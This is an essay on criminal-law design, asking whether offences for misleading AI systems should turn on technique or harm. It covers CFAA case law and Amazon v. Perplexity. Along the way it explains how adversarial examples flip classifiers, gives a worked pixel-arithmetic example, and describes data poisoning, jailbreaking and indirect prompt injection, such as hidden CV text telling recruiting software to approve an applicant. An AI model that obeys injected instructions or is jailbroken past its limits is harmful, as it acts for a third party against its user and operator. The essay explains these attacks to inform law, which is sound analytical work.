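# Should rules on manipulating AI systems turn on the technique used or the harm caused?

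## What is misleading an AI system, and how can a law define it?

A machine learning system is a computer program that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such systems match faces to watch lists, steer cars and answer questions in everyday language. Misleading an AI system means giving such a program input intended to make it err or exceed its operator's limits, without breaking into it. A demonstrator may do this to hide from a camera, and a saboteur may do it to crash a car. Legislators who want to stop the saboteur have to decide whether to prohibit the act of misleading the system, the damage that follows, or some combination of the two.

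In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), lawyers and computer security researchers at the University of Washington, compared make-up that defeats face recognition with a stop sign defaced so that a driverless car misreads it. The two cases involve "similar technical principles, but dissimilar secondary consequences". Most people, they thought, would see the make-up as a reasonable way to protect privacy and defacing the sign as a different kind of act. They call this judgement an intuition and did not survey anyone to test it. It is probably sound, although they concede that police forces may want avoiding face recognition to be a crime.

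Calo and colleagues reject, with good reason, a distinction between defaced road signs and make-up based on which can kill. Tricking a car does not always hurt anyone, and fooling a face recognition camera sometimes causes loss. In one of their hypothetical cases, a shoplifter wears make-up that makes the shop's cameras identify her as someone else, while the staff and other customers see her as she is. So a law that bans the technique punishes the demonstrator along with the saboteur, and a law that requires harm cannot be used against the saboteur until a car misses the sign and hits somebody.

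### How a small change produces a wrong answer

A classifier is a system that sorts inputs into categories. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a picture by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results. Suppose a total above zero means "stop sign" and a total below zero means "speed limit". Suppose also that the picture has 10,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An untouched photograph of a stop sign scores +0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly.

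Now somebody darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the total by only 0.0001 (0.01 × 0.01), but all 10,000 changes push it the same way, so it falls by 1, to −0.5, and the answer becomes "speed limit". Each pixel has changed by at most a hundredth of the brightness range, and a person looking at the picture would probably notice nothing. Random specks of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.01, so the large shift depends on somebody choosing the pattern.

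This reasoning comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). In general, the score can shift by the size of the change to each input, times the average size of the weights, times the number of inputs. Pictures are easy targets because they have thousands of pixels. Goodfellow and his colleagues tested this on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model erred on 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones. The alterations were visible, since each pixel changed by a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits easily.

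The sum is only an illustration. Modern image classifiers are deep networks, which pass the input through many layers of calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks fail for the same reason, because they behave in a nearly linear way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found markedly non-linear behaviour even very close to the original input. The explanation for the weakness is therefore in dispute, though its existence is not. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a change to the input calculated in a single step is very likely to flip the answer of a randomly initialised convolutional network, the design engineers commonly use for images. For a picture of 10,000 pixels, the change needed is on the order of a hundredth of the picture's overall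 magnitude, close to the smallest possible. The theorem concerns networks before training, so it does not settle how easily anyone could fool a particular camera on the market.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives computer scientists' usual definition of an adversarial example, which is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to cause a wrong prediction while keeping it close to the original on some chosen measure. It would be a mistake for a legislator to borrow this definition, because people who mislead real systems often use cruder methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity service ID.me in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody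 else, to claim unemployment benefits. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A statute limited to small, calculated changes would not cover the wigs. When Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, they found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

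### Ways of misleading a system, and how they differ from breaking in

The make-up and the defaced sign are both cases of evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained system misclassifies it. Data poisoning happens earlier, when somebody plants misleading examples in the data used to train the system. Calo and colleagues imagine a lender that invites the public to rate behaviour as risky or cautious, and a group of teenagers who send in thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all rated cautious. One of the teenagers, whose own page is full of skateboarding, then gets a loan and defaults. Like the make-up, poisoning can have legitimate uses. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers made some poisoning tools so that artists could protect the copyright in their work, but that a malicious user could do damage with the same tools.

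Language models generate text in reply to text, so people mislead them with words. Jailbreaking means wording requests so that a model produces what its developer trained or set it to refuse. The person doing it is normally the user, working through the interface the company provided. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that someone else's AI system will read, so that the system acts on them. The victim is often the system's user, who has done nothing wrong. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who puts hidden text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. He explains that the attack can work because a model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary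 between the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's data.

Sensor spoofing means feeding false physical signals to a machine's cameras, radar, laser sensors or satellite receiver. It overlaps with evasion when the sensor is a camera, but spoofing other sensors may have little to do with machine learning. For example, a satellite receiver that calculates its position with a fixed formula will report the wrong place if the signals are false. A statute about "artificial intelligence" could therefore cover one attack on a vehicle and miss another with the same result.

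Misleading an AI system differs from breaking into a computer, although the outcome can be identical. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) compares the two. Someone who intercepts a model while a customer is downloading it and alters it has committed what looks like ordinary hacking. The same is probably true of someone who exploits a programming flaw in image-processing software to make it mislabel a picture. A sticker on a road sign can produce the same wrong label while the software runs as its makers wrote it, using input from the camera they installed. The person who placed the sticker may never have touched the car's computer. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that one altered input often fools several different models, so an attacker can prepare it on their own model.

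Poisoning is even harder to define when a system learns from whatever the public sends it. Siva Kumar and colleagues ask at what point innocuous inputs become malicious, but they have no answer. It is also disputed whether hacking statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US federal one, cover any of this.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into elements. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drew up for US states, lists conduct, attendant circumstances and the result of conduct. A further element is fault, the state of mind that the offence requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009) uses much the same division for England and Wales. Under the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised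 Criminal Code*, a draft for Washington, a court may convict only if the prosecution proves every element beyond a reasonable doubt, so each element that a drafter adds can make a conviction harder to obtain.

In the stop sign case, the act is defacing the sign, and the consequence, if there is one, is a collision. The fault element might be an intention to injure, or only an awareness that injury was likely. Circumstances are facts that must be true at the time, such as the sign belonging to somebody else, and they can explain much of the moral difference between two cases. Calo and colleagues point out that nobody has a right to alter a stop sign, whereas a woman has every right to put make-up on her own face. Consent can work in the same way. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to the country's criminal code gives the absence of consent as an example of a physical element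 of an offence. Ownership does not settle every case, however, because a man who puts up a confusing board in his own garden, beside a road that driverless cars use, has not altered anyone else's property.

Choosing between technique and harm means choosing which of these elements to include. A person breaks a technique-based rule by doing a described act, whether or not harm follows. Criminal lawyers call such an offence a conduct crime. A person breaks a harm-based rule only if the act causes a described consequence, and this kind of offence is called a result crime. Here is a simplified offence written in both forms.

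*Technique-based:* "A person must not knowingly display in public a pattern designed to make a machine learning system misclassify what its camera records."

*Harm-based:* "A person must not recklessly injure another person by misleading a machine learning system."

| The prosecutor must prove | Technique-based version | Harm-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The accused displayed the pattern | The accused gave a system misleading input of any kind |
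| Circumstances | The place was public, and the pattern's design was to cause misclassification | The system used machine learning |
| Consequence | Nothing | Somebody suffered an injury |
| Causal link | Nothing | The misleading input caused that injury |
| Fault element | The accused knew that the place was public and what the pattern was for | The accused meant to mislead the system and knowingly took an unjustified risk of injury |

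To convict a demonstrator in patterned make-up under the first version, a prosecutor needs a photograph, an expert on the pattern and some evidence that the demonstrator knew its purpose. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that a camera was switched on. The saboteur is guilty as soon as his sticker is on the sign, which is what most people would want. But he can avoid guilt by using a false radar echo instead, because it displays no pattern.

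The second version does not cover the demonstrator, and it covers the radar echo only if someone is hurt and the prosecution can show that the echo caused the injury. Causation could be hard to prove, since the car may have had bad brakes. Calo and colleagues point out that a car whose camera misreads a sign might still detect it correctly with its laser sensor, so the defence can ask why this one did not. Siva Kumar and colleagues complained in 2018 that engineers were not building machine learning systems with forensics in mind, and without good logs the causal link may be impossible to prove. The shoplifter is not covered either, because theft is not injury. If the drafter adds "or causes financial loss", the prosecutor must still persuade a court that the make-up caused the loss, even though the woman took the goods herself.

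Drafters can choose a design between the technique-based and harm-based versions. An endangerment offence punishes creating a risk of harm, even if the harm never happens. The wording "displays a pattern that creates a danger to road users" covers the sticker before any crash and normally leaves out the face paint. A law can also require further intent, or ulterior intent, which is a purpose beyond the act itself. Adding "intending that someone be injured" to the technique-based version excludes the demonstrator without requiring an actual injury, but the prosecutor must then prove that intent.

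### Conduct does not have to mean a device

A conduct crime can be broader than the technique-based version above, which names a pattern and a camera. "Wearing a mask" and "making a false representation" both describe conduct without mentioning harm, but the first is limited to one technique. A person can make a false representation by letter, by telephone or through a website that did not exist when the legislature voted. A drafter therefore has to decide how widely to describe the act separately from whether the offence needs a consequence.

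The toy offence could take a broader form: "A person must not knowingly give a machine learning system false information about what it is sensing." That covers the sticker and the radar echo, and it is still a conduct crime. It is less clear whether it covers the demonstrator. Paint that makes the system match her to a named stranger seems to give it false information, but paint that only stops it from finding a face is closer to withholding information. Broad wording lasts longer, but it leaves that distinction to a judge, and the demonstrator may not find out whether she broke the law until her trial.

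Much of the argument over technique and harm confuses how broadly a law should describe the act with whether it should require harm. If a ban on particular patterns is useless within a few years because people have moved on to other methods, that is a reason to describe the act more broadly, but not to wait until someone is harmed. If waiting for harm is intolerable on the roads, a legislature can punish the act earlier without naming make-up, masks or stickers in the statute.

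## Why punish an act before harm, or wait for the harm?

People who want to confine criminal law to harm usually start from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society may coerce one of its members only "to prevent harm to others". The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a weaker version in *Harm to Others* (1984). He held that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if nothing else would work as well without greater drawbacks, but that there may be other good reasons too. Both versions are called the harm principle, which is moral advice that legislators can ignore. Binder and Fissell point out in *A Political Interpretation of Vagueness Doctrine* (2019) that American law does not explicitly require a crime to involve harm.

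The harm principle seems to protect the demonstrator with the painted face. She hurts nobody, so a state that wants to punish her has to say what harm it is preventing. There is also a good practical reason to require this of legislators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law*, defenders of the harm principle think that lawmakers tend to undervalue ways of life unlike their own and to underestimate the damage their policies do to people in very different circumstances. For example, legislators who have never had a reason to hide from a camera may well assume that only criminals have one.

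The harm principle is two principles, and only one of them protects the demonstrator. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, trace the confusion between them back to Mill. The harmful conduct principle holds that there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if it is harmful, while the harm prevention principle holds that there is good reason to criminalise it if doing so will efficiently prevent harm. For example, a ban on gun possession covers a lot of harmless conduct, because many people own guns safely, but it might still prevent deaths. A police force could defend a ban on camera-defeating make-up in the same way, by arguing that cameras help to catch robbers, even if no robber has ever worn the make-up.

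The police might also claim that the make-up is harmful in itself. Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to somebody's interests, and a camera's operator has an interest in identifying people. Some philosophers use a narrower definition, under which a person is harmed only by losing valuable abilities or opportunities, and a failed identification fits that less easily. But Bernard Harcourt, cited in Ferzan's *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013), complains that claims of harm have become so common that the harm principle no longer rules anything out. A harm-based rule therefore protects the demonstrator only if the drafter lists the harms that count.

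The harm principle does not require the law to wait for a crash. Duff and Marshall observe that nobody reads it as covering only conduct that causes harm, since the reasons for criminalising such conduct apply equally to conduct that creates a direct risk of harm. Mill's followers can therefore consistently support prosecuting the saboteur as soon as he puts his sticker on the stop sign. Anyone who wants to wait for an injury needs a further argument, either that causing the injury makes the wrong worse or that the drawbacks of intervening earlier are too great.

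### Two saboteurs and one crash

Suppose two men put identical stickers on stop signs at different junctions, both hoping for a crash. At each junction, a driverless car fails to stop. The first car kills a cyclist who is crossing, while the second drives through an empty junction. Most people would call the first man a killer and the second something less, and American law generally punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, even though neither man had any control over the traffic.

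This is an example of what philosophers call moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) describes the conflict. It seems obvious that people deserve moral judgement only for what depends on factors within their control, but equally obvious that the man who killed somebody did something worse. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made the problem famous in a pair of articles in the 1970s. Nagel called luck in how things turn out "resultant luck". Williams discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and who will rightly feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not. Some who deny that moral luck exists draw on this point. They think it is right for the two drivers, or the two saboteurs, to feel differently about what happened, but a mistake to conclude that one is more to blame.

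Alexander and Ferzan's *Crime and Culpability* applies this denial to all of criminal law. Their slogan is "Choice is a desert basis. Causation is not." People choose which risks to impose on others but not what results, so on this view the two saboteurs deserve the same punishment. The idea has some support in legal practice, since the Model Penal Code prescribes equal punishment for attempts and completed crimes in at least some cases.

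Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, replies that the argument from control would mean nobody is to blame for anything. It requires that a person lack control over anything that outside factors influence, but those factors also influence whether he tries at all, what he chooses and what kind of character he has. The second saboteur, for example, might have stayed at home if it had rained. Moore instead holds that people control a result if they have a reasonable chance of bringing it about or preventing it. The first saboteur could have prevented the cyclist's death by leaving the sign alone, so he controlled it in this sense, however unlikely a collision was.

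Moore's reply succeeds, but it only removes an objection to counting results. Walen (2010), in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, gives two reasons for counting them. First, punishing the person who caused an injury vindicates the victim by showing that she matters. When somebody carelessly endangers us but causes no harm, Walen thinks we are normally content with a reprimand. Second, we make far too many culpable choices for the state to punish every one, and the policing needed to try would be unbearable. Walen thinks it is better to warn people that they act at their own risk and to punish those whose risks lead to harm.

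The practical reason is the best argument for waiting, partly because it holds even if Alexander and Ferzan are right about desert. Its strength depends on the conduct. Almost every driver is inattentive now and then, but few people put stickers on stop signs, and the police can catch them without watching everybody else. Walen's worry applies much better to people who reword a request to get past a chatbot's refusal, because finding them means reading private conversations.

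If a rule waits for harm, the bad outcome can distort how people judge the act. In experiments by Kneer and Machery, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral luck, participants who compared two cases that differed only in outcome tended to blame both people equally. Other participants saw only one case, and they blamed the person more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought him more negligent. A jury also sees only one case, so it may infer from a bad outcome that the defendant was more careless than he was.

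None of this supports a technique-based rule. Alexander and Ferzan argue that what a person deserves depends on the risks she believes she is imposing and her reasons for imposing them, and the demonstrator believes she is imposing none. They also reject punishment for preparations that are not yet risky, so a man who has only printed his stickers would not be punished. Walen finds this hard to accept, and describes a gunman who chases his victim through a crowd but never gets a clear shot. On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, the gunman is guilty of frightening people but not of trying to kill anyone. Still, the most determined opponents of counting results would punish risk-taking done with a culpable state of mind, and would not punish harmless uses of a technique.

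### Causation when a model makes the mistake

A harm-based rule requires a causal link between the act and the injury, which courts usually divide into two parts. The first is cause in fact, meaning that the injury would not have happened but for what the defendant did. The second is legal or proximate cause, which excludes links too remote to justify punishment. LibreTexts' *Causation and Harm* gives the example of Henry, who shoves Mary just as lightning strikes her. The shove is a cause in fact because she would have lived without it, but no reasonable person could have foreseen the lightning.

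A model's error complicates the but-for test because models make errors anyway. Take some invented figures. A car's software misreads 2% of clean stop signs at dusk and 80% of signs with a particular sticker. In 100 passes it misreads the altered sign 80 times, and it would have misread a clean one about twice, so the sticker accounts for roughly 78 of the 80 errors. Now suppose that a cruder sticker raises the error rate only from 2% to 3%. It accounts for about one error in three, and on those figures alone no jury could be sure that it caused the error that led to the crash. (Both calculations assume that the sticker never corrects a mistake the car would otherwise have made.)

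Good records could settle the matter without statistics. If the car saved its camera footage and the manufacturer still has the same version of the software, engineers can in principle edit the sticker out, run the software on the edited footage and see whether the car would have stopped. Nobody can do this with a human driver. Data poisoning is much harder to test because engineers would have to retrain the model without the planted examples. Training usually involves some randomness, so the new model might differ for reasons unrelated to the poisoning.

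Poisoning also raises the problem of harm that no individual causes. Andreas von Hirsch, a criminal law theorist whose classification Duff and Marshall discuss, calls this accumulative harm. A whole town's rubbish in a river may damage people's health even though no single household's rubbish makes a difference. In the example of the teenagers who taught a lender's system that skateboarders are cautious, each teenager could truthfully say that the lender would have lost its money even without her pictures. A strict but-for test might therefore clear them all.

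Legal causation depends partly on what happens between the defendant's act and the injury. Another person's free and deliberate act can break the causal chain, and a defence lawyer might argue that the car's decision to keep going did so. That argument should fail. Duff and Marshall remark that responsibility does not shift so readily onto an intervener who is not a responsible agent, such as a young child, and a classifier is even less of a responsible agent than a child. The misreading also differs from the lightning because the saboteur intended it.

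The difficult cases are those in which other people also contributed to the harm. A safety driver may have been looking at her phone, or the manufacturer may have known about the weakness and sold the car anyway. Somebody may have read what a jailbroken model wrote and then decided to use it. How a court should sort these out depends on what proximate cause is. *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (Beebee, 2013) describes Moore's view that the law should track a real relation that exists whatever anyone thinks of it. Legal realists think that judges are really deciding who ought to answer for the injury. Two of them, quoted in *Proximate Cause Explained*, suggested the name "responsible cause". If the realists are right, a court applying a harm-based rule still has to judge the act, because to choose between the person who placed the sticker and the careless manufacturer, it has to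 decide how badly each behaved.

### Attempts and endangerment

In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, Duff distinguishes attacks from endangerments. An attacker intends harm, so his action fails if no harm occurs. Someone who merely endangers others does not intend to hurt them but cares too little whether he does, and may be relieved when nobody is hurt. An attempt is a failed attack. The saboteur who hopes for a crash commits an attempt once he has gone beyond mere preparation. A teenager who puts up the same sticker to film a confused car does not commit one, although the danger to the cyclist is identical.

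There are good reasons not to punish attempts at the earliest possible moment. Andrew Ashworth, whom Ferzan quotes, argues that people should have the chance to change their minds before taking a decisive step, and that convicting anyone who does any act with a bad intention would give the police too much power. He would require an act close to the crime and a high level of culpability. On that view, the law could punish someone for fixing one of the stickers to a sign, but not for just printing them.

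The teenager's case needs an endangerment offence, and legal systems differ over how general it should be. The Model Penal Code has a broad offence covering reckless conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. English law, as Duff describes it, punishes only particular ways of endangering people. Cahill, in the *University of Colorado Law Review*, contrasts the ideal of a few general rules with the project of criminalising particular kinds of risky conduct one by one. A general offence would cover both the sticker and the false radar echo. But Duff notes that neither English law nor the Code makes it a crime to endanger property as such, so a general offence of this kind would not protect the lender whose system the teenagers misled.

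Placani (2016), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that deliberately imposing a risk on others without their consent can both wrong and harm them, even if nothing comes of the risk. If that is correct, some endangerment offences satisfy even a strict version of the harm principle.

A drafter still has to decide whether the prosecution must prove danger in the particular case. Duff and Marshall imagine somebody driving round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If a car is coming the other way, the driver has endangered someone, which German theorists call concrete endangerment. If the road is empty, he has only taken the risk of endangering someone, which they call abstract endangerment. The German Criminal Code punishes both kinds of endangerment by drunk drivers. Driving while too drunk to drive safely carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the driver thereby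 endangers somebody's life, limb or valuable property.

The distinction matters for software because engineers can sometimes find out afterwards what a machine would have done. Suppose they show that the only driverless car on the road that night would have read the altered sign correctly from every angle. If risk means an objective probability, the sticker arguably created none. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues more generally that probability cannot account for most endangerment offences. But the saboteur did not know how the car would respond, just as the driver at the blind corner did not know that the road was clear. The words "may place" in the Model Penal Code cover both of them. A statute that requires proof of actual danger would let the saboteur off because that car happened to be able to read the altered sign.

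The legislature can go further and ban a type of act because it is usually dangerous, without requiring proof of danger in each case. Under the ordinary drink-driving limit, a driver is guilty even if she knows from tests that she drives perfectly well slightly over it. Duff and Marshall say that calling this abstract endangerment hides the fact that she has endangered nobody and has not even taken an unreasonable risk. They still defend such limits, because telling drivers to be careful does not work and an exception for those who can safely exceed the limit would attract the overconfident. They conclude that the state is entitled to set a strict rule for everyone, that citizens ought to obey it, and that disobeying it is a wrong even when it is safe. A ban on altering any traffic sign is the same kind of rule, since it applies even to a researcher who has checked that no driverless car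 uses the road.

### Who else the ban catches

In *Overcriminalization* (2008), Douglas Husak is suspicious of rules that punish an act before it causes harm. He argues that people have a right not to be punished unless they have done something wrong, because punishment deliberately harms and stigmatises them. He would also require that more than half of those who break such a rule cause harm or create an unjustified risk. He accepts that a legislature sometimes cannot separate people who know their conduct is safe from people who are merely lucky, and that the law may then have to cover both, though he regards this as unfortunate.

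Ferzan thinks that even this concedes too much. She asks why Mario Andretti, the racing driver, must keep to 55 miles an hour. Even if a legislature cannot write a rule that exempts him, she argues, it doesn't follow that a court must punish him once it knows he was safe. Duff and Marshall would answer that he wronged his fellow citizens by ignoring a rule made for everyone's protection. Ferzan's response to earlier arguments of this sort is that if the wrong is selfishness or arrogance, it is not the offence charged.

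Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on what people must give up to follow the rule. Suppose a man keeps a gun safely on his wall because he likes the look of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on criminal law presents the argument that he has no valid complaint if the state punishes him, because he could easily have done without the gun and excusing him would encourage others to keep guns in the mistaken belief that they were safe. Much the same applies to the researcher with the traffic sign, who can ask for permission or build a test track. It doesn't apply to the demonstrator, because the ban stops her from attending a protest without being identified, and she has no easy substitute for that.

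Bans on possession reach even further. Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law*, calls underage possession of alcohol doubly abstract, because a young person is not necessarily immature and may not drink the alcohol she has. A ban on owning a scarf that defeats face recognition would have the same defect, because the owner may never wear it in front of a camera, or may do so with no crime in mind. For products that can help someone else commit a crime, Andrew Simester and von Hirsch propose asking what the product's core function is. As Ferzan reports, they would let a legislature use this test to restrict military flamethrowers but not cars, and in borderline cases they would require that the person intend the product to be used for crime. The scarf is a borderline case at best, because its function is to defeat cameras, which need not injure anyone.

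### A break-even sum

Some simple arithmetic shows how much turns on the proportion of harmful uses and the size of the harm. Imagine a legislature choosing between a ban on a technique and a rule that applies only after harm. Let *p* be the share of uses that are harmful and *H* the loss from each harmful use. Let *d* be the extra share of that loss that the ban would prevent, compared with the harm-based rule. It might do so because the police can step in earlier, or because prosecutors no longer have to prove causation. Let *c* be the cost of the ban to each innocent user, who has to give up the technique or risk prosecution. Averaged over all uses, the ban comes out ahead if

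*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

The left side is the harm that only the ban prevents, and the right side is the ban's cost to innocent users. The figures below are invented, and the amounts are in dollars.

| Imagined technique | *p* | *d* | *H* | *c* | Extra harm prevented | Cost to innocent users | Does the ban pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless, moderate losses | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 198 | No |
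| Half the uses harmful, very large losses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 250,000 | 100 | Yes |
| Mostly harmless, very large losses | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 198 | Yes |

The first row roughly reflects how a defender of face paint would see face paint, and the second how most people would see tampering with stop signs. In the first row, the ban would pass if the loss from each harmful use were above $39,600, or if more than about 3.8% of uses were harmful. Neither threshold is very far from the starting figures, so two honest people with slightly different estimates could reach opposite conclusions.

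The third row is troubling because the ban passes easily although 99 out of every 100 uses are harmless. If the harmless uses also create no unjustified risk, the ban fails Husak's test by a wide margin. The sum includes the wrong of convicting people who did nothing wrong only as part of *c*, which a large enough *H* can always outweigh. Someone who thinks that people have a right not to suffer undeserved punishment will not accept this, whatever the figures.

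If the legislature replaces the ban in the first row with an endangerment offence, *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, because proving danger is harder than proving that someone used a technique. But only one innocent user in twenty has reason to worry, which cuts the average cost from $200 to $10. The extra harm prevented is 30 and the cost is 9.9, so the narrower offence passes the test that the ban failed.

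The estimates are open to challenge. If saboteurs can switch techniques, *d* may be close to zero, and a more broadly worded ban would impose *c* on more innocent people. Legislators are probably most likely to misjudge *c*, because they may seldom meet the people who bear it.

Simester and von Hirsch set out a standard method, similar to this sum, for deciding what to criminalise. The first two steps are to assess the gravity and likelihood of the harm, and to weigh them against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty. The third is to check whether the prohibition would infringe rights such as privacy or free expression. If it would, the legislature must not enact it, whatever the first two steps suggest. A ban on hiding one's face from cameras at a demonstration could infringe both of those rights, and whether it does so does not depend on the value of *H* in the table.

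## Do computer-misuse laws treat tricking a model as hacking?

The CFAA already has one rule based on technique and another based on harm. Its access offence depends mainly on how someone got into a computer, and its damage offence depends on what happened to the computer as a result. Congress wrote the law with intruders in mind. According to a popular story that Calo and colleagues repeat, President Reagan saw *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and met his security advisers about it the next day. A prosecutor who charged someone under the CFAA for putting a sticker on a stop sign to fool a driverless car would have to apply the law to a person who never broke into a computer.

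Both offences concern a "protected computer". Judges read that term to include practically anything connected to the internet, and one appeals court has held that an ordinary mobile phone is a computer. A driverless car or a networked camera would almost certainly qualify, so the dispute would be about what the accused did to it.

### Getting in

A person commits the access offence by intentionally accessing a protected computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtaining information. Obtaining information is technically a consequence, but reading a file is enough, so guilt depends mostly on whether the person had permission for the access.

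For years, appeals courts disagreed about people who misused access they had been given. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) counted four courts that convicted people for using their access for an improper purpose, such as one their employer's policy forbade. Three others convicted only people who had no right to the information for any purpose, which in practice meant people who had bypassed a technical barrier.

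The Supreme Court rejected the purpose test in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, was entitled to use a police database only for police work, but he searched it in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he had not entered any part of the computer that was closed to him. It called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, which depends on whether a person may enter a computer, or a particular area of it, and not on his reasons for doing so.

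The Court left open whether only technical barriers can restrict access, or whether a contract or policy can too. An AI company could still argue that its terms of service deny access to certain users. But a term that forbids users from deceiving the service limits what they do after they have access, which looks much like the rule Van Buren broke.

Someone who tricks a machine he is allowed to use is in a similar position. In *United States v. Kane*, which Calo and colleagues describe, a gambler found a software flaw that made an electronic poker machine declare him the winner if he pressed a series of buttons in a particular order. The court agreed with the prosecution that the machine was a protected computer, but it would not apply the CFAA because he had not circumvented any security. The decision is unpublished and carries little weight as precedent. Still, its reasoning suits evasion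 well, because a classifier that labels whatever its camera captures has no security measure for a sticker to circumvent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide who is "accessing" a website when software does the browsing. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the software as a human shopper to get past Amazon's barriers, so the dispute was partly about misleading a computer.

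In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can withdraw a third party's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter, even if users have willingly given that party their passwords.

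The Ninth Circuit overturned her order on 4 August. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon had satisfied the trial judge about the loss but failed on access. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, and only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

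The rule of lenity, which requires courts to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, was another reason for caution. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, says courts tend to forget this rule in CFAA cases. Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an AI browser.

On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The judges had preserved, in a footnote, Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon may still win without any court finding that Perplexity's conduct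 was hacking.

The ruling covers only this software and these facts, and the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Even so, it makes evasion harder to prosecute as unauthorised access. If sending instructions to a browser that then contacts Amazon does not count as entering Amazon's computers, it is hard to see how putting a sticker on a post could count as entering a car's computer.

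Federal law may not cover indirect prompt injection. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a shopper's assistant reads them and orders goods from the shopper's account. Under the court's reasoning, the assistant cannot be the one accessing the shop's computers. The shopper has permission to use the account and never wanted the goods, while the attacker has had no contact with the shop. Amazon also relied on a California statute that applies to a person who causes unauthorised access, which fits the attacker better. A federal court might still apply federal law by treating the attacker as the person using the assistant, but the judges in the Amazon case had no reason to consider that.

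### Causing damage

The CFAA's damage offence applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation, even if they never gained access to it. The Act defines damage as any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information.

Intentional damage is a result crime, but the required result is an effect on a computer. Harm to people mostly affects the sentence. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to ten if it also causes one of several listed harms, such as physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, or losses of $5,000 or more in a year.

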